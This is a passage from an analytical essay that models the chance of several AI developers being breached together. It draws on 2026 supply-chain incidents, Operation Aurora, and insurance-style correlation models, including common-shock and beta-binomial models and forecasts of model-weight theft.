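Breaches of shared suppliers could also link the developers' risks. On 21 May 2026, ThaiCERT's *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension* reported that attackers had copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious add-on for a code editor. TeamPCP claimed responsibility. Companies across the software industry store code on GitHub, but ThaiCERT names no AI developer among the victims.

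The Mercor case comes closer to a shared breach. Mercor supplies training data to several AI developers, and it said in spring 2026 that the March compromise of LiteLLM had affected it. Data stolen from such a supplier could reveal how more than one developer trains its models, but the theft would count as one intrusion, at the supplier, as in the MOVEit case.

A supplier breach can also affect only one developer, as far as outsiders can tell. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that intruders at Mixpanel, a web-analytics company, had taken the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's API customers. The intruders did not enter OpenAI's systems.

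### Operation Aurora

The best-known early campaign by a state-linked group against many technology companies predates today's AI industry. In January 2010, Google announced that attackers operating from China had broken into its corporate network the month before and stolen intellectual property. Google also reported that the same campaign had targeted at least twenty other large companies in technology, finance, media and chemicals. Adobe disclosed an attack on the same day. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora and traced some of the break-ins to a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The Chinese government denied involvement.

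The Aurora attackers, unlike those in the 2026 cases, chose their victims. Google concluded that one of their main aims was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and McAfee found that they also targeted the systems where companies store source code.

Google is the only confirmed victim of Aurora that is now a leading AI developer, so in a study of today's developers the campaign has a size of 1. Aurora is evidence that states run campaigns against many technology companies at once. The SolarWinds attackers did the same a decade later, and viewed some of Microsoft's source code. But we can't use Aurora to estimate how many AI developers such a campaign would reach now, because there are several of them and their models are worth far more.

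### The record, by campaign and developer

| Campaign | Developer | Status | What the attackers took | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009–10 | Google | Compromised | Intellectual property | Google |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | None named | Users exposed | Users' credentials | LiteLLM |
| Axios, March 2026 | OpenAI | Exposed, malware ran | Probably nothing, though a signing certificate was at risk | OpenAI |
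| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | OpenAI | Compromised | Limited credentials from code repositories | OpenAI |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Mistral | Compromised | Disputed; the attackers claim about 5 GB of source code | Mistral for the intrusion, TeamPCP for the 5 GB |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | None named | Users exposed | Users' credentials | LiteLLM, quoted by The Hacker News |

Only Mini Shai-Hulud has two victim rows. The 2026 record for AI developers therefore has one campaign with two victims under a strict count, or two campaigns with three victim rows between them under a loose one. The LiteLLM attacks get no campaign row in such a study until a developer confirms it was a victim.

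### Stolen credentials and model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without its developer. None of the accounts of these attacks reports that anyone took weights. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property, and Mistral denied that they had reached its research environments. The stolen material that TeamPCP advertised to buyers was source code and repositories.

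The 5 GB allegedly stolen is also too small to contain the weights of a large model. It averages about 11 MB for each of the 450 repositories, which is typical of source code. At two bytes per parameter, 5 GB would hold a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and Mistral's first public model, a small one released in 2023, has about 7 billion.

Stolen credentials can still bring attackers closer to model weights, since a cloud key might open the storage where a developer keeps them. The risk depends on what each key can open and how fast the victim cancels it. OpenAI reported cancelling sessions and replacing credentials across all affected repositories, and it found no later access by the attackers. If a developer misses a key, as LiteLLM did, the attackers might be able to get in again.

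### Developers that have not reported anything

Companies choose what to disclose, and both confirmed victims of Mini Shai-Hulud had problems that outsiders could see. OpenAI needed its users to update their apps, and Mistral's poisoned packages were on public registries. A company with an infected laptop but no publicly visible problem would have had less reason to announce it. The absence of Anthropic, Google or Meta from the table is therefore weak evidence that the campaign missed them.

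If each compromised developer independently had a 50% chance of disclosing its intrusion, a campaign that reached four developers would have a 69% chance of producing two or fewer disclosures. An observed campaign size of two is a minimum, and a true size of four would not be surprising.

The 2026 attackers were also mostly after money. TeamPCP steals credentials and extorts its victims, and even the North Korea-linked group behind the Axios attack is financially motivated. Spies try harder to stay hidden, so their campaigns are the most likely to be missing from the public record.

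## Calculating the chance that several AI developers are compromised together

Mini Shai-Hulud is the only campaign known to have reached two AI developers, and nobody can estimate joint probabilities from a single case. An analyst has to assume how the risks are connected, calculate what follows, and check which assumptions affect the result most. In the invented example used here, five AI developers each have a 5% chance of an intrusion in a given year (p = 0.05), and we want the chance that attackers get into at least one, at least two, and all five.

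### Five independent developers

If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that none is compromised is 0.95^5 = 77.4%, which leaves a 22.6% chance that at least one is. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4 = 20.4%, which leaves 2.3% for two or more. The chance that all five are compromised in the same year is 0.05^5, about 0.00003%, or once in 3.2 million years.

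### Adding a common shock

Now suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a common shock, such as a poisoned update to a tool that all five developers use. If the shock happens, attackers get into each developer independently with probability q = 0.5.

If each developer also kept its own 5% risk, p would rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%, and the comparison would mix up more risk with more clustering. To keep p at 5%, we lower each developer's own risk, a, until

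(1 − a)(1 − 0.04 × 0.5) = 0.95

which gives a = 3.06%. In a year with a shock, a developer escapes only if it avoids both the shock and its own risk, so it falls with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.969 = 51.5%. Within either kind of year the developers are independent, so the earlier arithmetic works for each kind.

| | Year without a shock | Year with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 96% | 4% |
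| A given developer falls | 3.06% | 51.5% |
| None falls | 85.6% | 2.7% |
| Exactly one falls | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Two or more fall | 0.9% | 83.1% |
| All five fall | 0.000003% | 3.6% |

Weighting the two columns by 96% and 4% gives the yearly figures:

- At least one falls: 1 − (0.96 × 0.856 + 0.04 × 0.027) = 17.7%
- Two or more fall: 0.96 × 0.9% + 0.04 × 83.1% = 4.2%
- All five fall: 0.04 × 3.6% = 0.145%, or about once in 690 years

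One developer's compromise also raises the estimated risk for the others. Shock years account for 0.04 × 51.5% = 2.06 percentage points of each developer's 5% risk, so if one developer is compromised, there is a 41% chance that it is a shock year. The probability that a given other developer is also compromised is then 0.41 × 51.5% + 0.59 × 3.06% = 23%, compared with 5% under independence.

### Why clustering lowers the chance of any compromise

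The average number of developers compromised in a year is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 with or without the shock, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. The shock concentrates the same average number of compromises in fewer years, so a year with at least one victim has 0.25/0.177 = 1.4 victims on average, compared with 0.25/0.226 = 1.1 under independence.

If five developers each have a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised ranges from 5%, if all five are always compromised together, to 25%, if no two are ever compromised in the same year. These limits hold for any kind of dependence. Independence gives 22.6%, which is close to the upper limit, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes it can overstate the chance by a factor of up to 4.5 but can understate it only slightly. The chance that all five are compromised can be anywhere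 from zero to 5%, and is almost zero under independence.

The chance that all the developers are compromised can't exceed the chance that the best-protected one is. One very secure developer therefore makes it unlikely that all of them are compromised, even if the others are poorly protected.

Someone who fears that a single stolen model could do great damage should look mainly at the chance that at least one developer is compromised, which clustering lowers somewhat when p is fixed. Someone who wants at least one developer to remain secure should look at the chance that all of them are compromised.

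### The same correlation with different extremes

The correlation between two developers in the shock example is

ρ = (P(both fall) − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = (0.0115 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 = 0.19

where the chance that both fall, 0.0115, is 5% × 23%. Analysts often summarise dependence with this one number, but it describes only pairs of developers.

The beta-binomial model shows what it leaves out. It has no separate shock. Each year has its own risk, which all five developers share, and that risk follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, A and B. The mean is A/(A + B) and the correlation is 1/(A + B + 1). Setting these to 0.05 and 0.19 gives A = 0.213 and B = 4.05. The chance that nobody falls is a product of five terms,

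B/(A + B) × (B + 1)/(A + B + 1) × … × (B + 4)/(A + B + 4) = 83.3%

and replacing every B in the numerators with A gives the chance that all five fall, 0.09%.

A third model uses an all-or-nothing shock, which lets attackers into all five developers whenever it occurs. The model gives p = 5% and ρ = 0.19 when the shock has a 0.99% chance of occurring each year and each developer has a separate 4.05% risk of compromise.

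| Developers that fall | Independent | Shock, q = 0.5 | Beta-binomial | All-or-nothing shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22.6% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| Two or more | 2.3% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Three or more | 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 0.145% | 0.09% | 0.99% |

The last three columns have the same p and the same correlation, but the chance that all five developers are compromised varies by a factor of eleven. In all three models, once one developer is compromised, a given second developer has a 23% chance of being compromised too. Once two are compromised, the chance for a given third is 35% in the beta-binomial, 48% with the q = 0.5 shock and 86% with the all-or-nothing shock. Data on pairs of victims can't distinguish between these models, so the analyst needs to know how many developers one campaign could reach.

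Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) models 200 policies, each with a 20% chance of a $1 million loss that depends partly on a common event, such as a newly discovered flaw in standard software. The expected loss is $40 million at any correlation, but at ρ = 0.3 the insurer has a non-negligible chance of losing $100 million in one period. If the policies were independent, the standard deviation would be about $5.7 million, so a $100 million loss would be more than ten standard deviations above the mean.

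### Not knowing p also creates dependence

The beta-binomial also applies when intrusions at the five developers are independent and all five have the same p, but the forecaster doesn't know what p is. If attackers get into one developer, the forecaster should raise the estimate of p, and with it the forecast for the other four, even though the first intrusion doesn't make the others more likely.

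If a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the chance that all five developers are compromised is the average of 0.01^5 and 0.09^5. That is about nine times what it would be if p were known to be 5%. The chance that two or more are compromised rises from 2.3% to 3.4%. Averaging the probabilities before raising to the fifth power gives too low an answer, which is an easy mistake to make when experts disagree and someone takes the mean of their estimates.

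The beta distribution above represents a much more uncertain forecaster, who gives even odds that p is below about 0.7% but can't rule out a p of 30%.

Both readings give the same figures for next year but different ones for a decade. If the shared risk changes at random from year to year, the chance of ten years without a compromise is 0.833^10 = 16%. If p is fixed but unknown, the chance is 56%, because the same low p may apply throughout. A forecaster who treats p as fixed also learns faster. A year with no compromises lowers the estimate of p from 5% to 2.3%, and a year in which one of the five developers is compromised raises it to 13%.

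A realistic forecast has both kinds of dependence. Real shocks connect the developers, and nobody knows p to within a factor of several.

### Correlation inside a firm and between firms

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) is the best-known early study of the problem. According to a summary on Harvard's Cybersecurity Wiki, its main distinction is between internal correlation, where many systems in one firm fail together, and global correlation, where many firms fail together. An insider attack has high internal correlation and low global correlation, because a dishonest employee can damage much of one company but has no access to others. By contrast, worms that exploited Microsoft Windows, such as Blaster and Sasser, infected millions of computers across the world.

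Internal correlation affects whether a firm wants insurance, since a firm can absorb the failure of one machine but may not survive the failure of all of them. Global correlation affects the price an insurer has to charge. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) summarises the conclusion that cyber insurance suits risks with high internal and low global correlation, and that system managers should emphasise platform diversity.

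Internal correlation determines how much attackers can take once they are inside an AI developer's systems, and global correlation determines how many developers are compromised in the same year. A developer can reduce internal correlation by separating its systems, but it can't reduce global correlation on its own, because that also depends on what its competitors run.

Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure global correlation. They fitted a beta-binomial model and a one-factor model to data from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. In the one-factor model, each machine has a hidden risk made up of a shared part and an individual part. Böhme and colleagues report that the honeypot study found positive dependence among 35 sensors around the world, including a tendency for extreme levels of activity to coincide.

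Böhme and colleagues caution that honeypots measure threats, not losses. Suppose two firms are always attacked in the same 40% of years, and each attack succeeds with probability 12.5%, independently at each firm. The attacks are then perfectly correlated, and each firm has a 5% yearly risk of compromise. Both are compromised in the same year with probability 0.4 × 0.125² = 0.6%, so the correlation between intrusions is only 0.08. A correlation measured on attack attempts, however high, therefore can't replace the 0.19 in the example.

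### Splitting the hit probability

In the shock example, q = 0.5 combines several things that can go right or wrong for an attacker. It helps to split it into three:

- **Exposure.** The developer uses the affected software, supplier or service.
- **Selection.** The attackers decide to make use of the access they have there.
- **Reach.** From that foothold, they get to the asset the analyst is asking about.

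Exposure is hard to keep low. A report on protecting model weights by RAND, the US research institute, defines five security levels. The highest calls for strong limits on software providers, such as using only software that the company wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how long that level would take to reach, guesses that a list of all the software that researchers at one leading AI company use would be longer than the essay itself. Two companies with lists that long will share many entries.

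Selection varies most between kinds of attacker. It is close to 1 for a credential-stealing worm and was below 1% for the SolarWinds attackers.

Reach depends on the outcome being forecast. It is close to 1 for an intrusion into any of a developer's systems, because that requires very little. It is much lower for weight theft, and both developers that Mini Shai-Hulud entered reported that their most sensitive assets were untouched. Forecasts of intrusions and weight theft therefore need different values of q, even for the same campaign.

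Splitting q this way also shows which parts of it the developers share. If exposure is 0.9, selection 0.8 and reach 0.7, q is about 0.5. The question is then how often a shock compromises all five developers, leaving aside each developer's own risk.

| What the developers share | Chance that a shock gets all five | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all three are separate for each developer | 0.504^5 = 3.3% | 0.13% |
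| Selection: the attackers want all five or none | 0.8 × 0.63^5 = 7.9% | 0.32% |
| Selection and reach: the method works everywhere or nowhere | 0.56 × 0.9^5 = 33% | 1.3% |

A factor counts once in the calculation if the developers share it and five times if each developer has its own. Each developer's risk from a shock is the same in all three rows, so the difference between the rows depends entirely on whether a single decision or technical fact determines the outcome for all five.

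### Reasons for stronger dependence

A state that wants advanced AI has much the same reason to attack every leading developer, so if it targeted one, it would probably target the others too. It may also want to compare what it finds, or have a second target in case the first attack fails. This shared targeting is the main reason to think that AI developers' risks are more closely linked than those of five random technology companies.

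The developers also rely on some of the same software. Böhme and colleagues point out that software on all major platforms uses open-source libraries such as OpenSSL, so flaws in these libraries can affect firms that otherwise run different systems. They also warn that a few large cloud companies could cause failures at all their customers.

An attack method can itself be a common cause. Intruders with a working exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about can use it against five companies with little more effort than against one.

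Contagion adds to the chance of joint compromise when firms are connected. In a model that Böhme and colleagues describe, a firm's chance of a loss depends on the security of every firm it is linked to. For example, attackers reached the US retailer Target in 2013 through one of its suppliers. Böhme and colleagues found no study measuring this effect in a real network. Competing AI developers seldom have access to each other's systems, so direct contagion is probably a smaller concern than a common supplier.

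### Reasons for weaker or negative dependence

A firm that spends more on security after an attack is harder to breach next time, as in Callegaro and colleagues' model. If AI developers watch each other's incidents, an intrusion at one can also make the next attempt at another less likely to succeed.

In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee applies this idea to model theft. He writes that AI companies would tighten security after a theft, so attackers might have only "one chance". He then doubts this argument, because security is hard and attackers may well get many chances.

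How much warnings help depends largely on the speed of the campaign. Mini Shai-Hulud reached two developers despite an early public alarm, while defenders had no warning of the SolarWinds campaign to act on for over a year. Warnings work best against a campaign that hits its victims one after another over weeks and is conspicuous enough to be detected, and a careful state would try to avoid running that kind of campaign.

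Tightening security also takes time. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) imagines China stealing the weights of the leading US model in early 2027. Even though the US government then makes security a top priority, raising it from the third RAND level to the fifth takes about 12 months. A second theft during that time would face only partly improved defences.

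Attackers also have limited staff. In the extreme case, there is one group that can attack only one developer a year. It picks one of the five at random and succeeds in 25% of years. Each developer still has p = 5%, but two are never compromised in the same year, and the correlation is −0.05.

This limit is tighter for larger operations. On RAND's scale, which Dean reproduces, a standard operation by a leading state takes about 100 people, up to $10 million and a year, and more than 100 of these occur worldwide each year. Five of them would need about 500 people and up to $50 million, which a large state could supply. A top-priority operation takes about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years. Running five of those at once would strain any agency, so negative dependence is most plausible for the hardest targets.

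A thief who already has the best model may also have less reason to steal the second best. This applies less to source code and research ideas, which differ between developers.

Over a single year, the case for positive dependence is stronger than the case against it. The arguments against it mostly involve effects that take time or apply only to the most expensive operations, while a common supplier or a shared flaw has an immediate effect. Over several years the balance could shift, because developers would have time to react to the first theft.

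### Changing the inputs

Each row below varies one thing in the shock example and keeps each developer's own risk at 3.06%, so p changes when the shock becomes more or less dangerous.

| Change | p | At least one | Two or more | All five | Another falls, given that one has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 17.7% | 4.2% | 0.145% | 23% |
| Shocks twice as frequent, 8% a year | 6.9% | 21.0% | 7.5% | 0.29% | 32% |
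| Shock hits harder, q = 0.8 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 44% |
| Shock hits less hard, q = 0.2 | 3.8% | 16.7% | 2.1% | 0.002% | 8% |
| Delayed updates stop half the shocks | 4.0% | 16.1% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 15% |
| Two separate suppliers | 5.0% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 0.006% | 12% on average |

The chance that at least one developer is compromised stays between 16% and 21% throughout, because most of it comes from the developers' own risks. The chance that all five are compromised varies by a factor of about 600. Most of that variation comes from q, which the calculation raises to the fifth power. Doubling the frequency of shocks only doubles the chance that all five are compromised.

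Delaying package updates would probably have blocked all six poisoned packages of 2026, so it is cautious to assume that delays stop half of all shocks if many shocks take this form. A delay of a day or so would not stop a campaign like SolarWinds, in which customers ran the poisoned versions for months.

Waiting also postpones security fixes. If this raised each developer's own risk from 3.06% to 4.04%, p would be back at 5%. The chance that all five are compromised would still be about half what it was, but the chance that at least one is compromised would rise to 20.2%. Developers can avoid most of this added risk by exempting urgent fixes from the delay.

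Using separate suppliers changes the pattern of compromises without reducing their average number. In the table, three developers use one supplier and two use another, and each supplier has an independent 4% chance of a shock. Each developer's exposure is unchanged, so p stays the same. The chance that all five are compromised drops by a factor of 23, because that now requires either shocks at both suppliers in the same year or some developers being compromised through their own risks. The chance that two or more are compromised hardly changes, because a shock at either supplier can still compromise at least two developers, and there are now two suppliers where a shock can happen.

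These gains require the suppliers to be independent, because two suppliers that build on the same open-source library can fail together. *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers, found that spreading policies over several regions has a similar limit, because worldwide events dominate the worst losses.

Warnings can also be more useful when developers have different defences. Woods and Simpson simulated an insurer that learns from attacks on its clients and shares what it learns. They assume that a given weakness costs the same to exploit at every client, since firms with similar systems share vulnerabilities, and that the attacker always takes the cheapest unguarded one. Sharing the information could raise the net revenue of all the firms, but only if their defences differed. If five AI developers left the same weaknesses unguarded, attackers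 could use one route against all of them, and a warning from the first victim might come too late for the rest. Different defences would lower the shared part of q and give the other developers a chance to learn from the first attack.

### Published estimates for AI developers

Published forecasts about AI developers mostly concern the theft of weights from a particular company or from at least one company. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with a researcher from the RAND project, describes routes ranging from insiders to attacks through software suppliers. An analyst would expect the insider route to be mostly specific to each developer and the supplier route to be shared, so a joint forecast needs an estimate of how much risk the developers share as well as a probability of theft.

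Dean's forecast is the most detailed. It defines each security level by a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt of a given strength to steal the weights within two months. A developer that only just meets the standard has a 5% risk per attempt. If a state made one attempt on each of five such developers, the chance of at least one theft would be 22.6% under independence, as in the first calculation above. If it made six successive attempts on one developer, the chance of at least one theft would be 26.5% under independence. The true figure should be lower, because the same weakness or strength would probably decide several of the attempts.

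The forecast follows one leading company in each country, so it doesn't need or make an assumption about independence between developers. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. He reports strong consensus that one would, and takes this as a sign that current security is far from able to stop a state. A single theft would make the answer yes, so the poll doesn't show whether respondents expected one victim or several.

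Dean assumes that about 1,000 people have access to secrets at the leading US company and that roughly 0.5% of them are leaking secrets to China. If the same held at five companies and each employee were an independent case, a company would have at least one leaker with probability 99.3%, and all five would with probability 97%. Dependence between companies would barely change the chance that all five have a leaker, because that chance is already close to 1. But the 0.5% is his assumption, based on spying in the Manhattan Project, and a leaking employee doesn't necessarily have a way to copy weights.

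Forecasting questions have the same limitation as the poll. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* is about theft from a leading AI developer before 2030. Another question listed on Mantic covers four named companies and resolves yes if any of them announces that someone stole its weights. Both count only thefts that become public, so they would miss a successful spy who is never caught.

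Turning a probability for "any of four companies" into a probability for each company requires an assumption about dependence. Suppose forecasters put the chance that at least one of the four loses its model weights at 15% (an invented figure). If the companies are independent, each has a 4% risk, and the chance that all four lose their weights is about 1 in 400,000. If they are always compromised together, each company's risk is 15%, and so is the chance that all four lose their weights.
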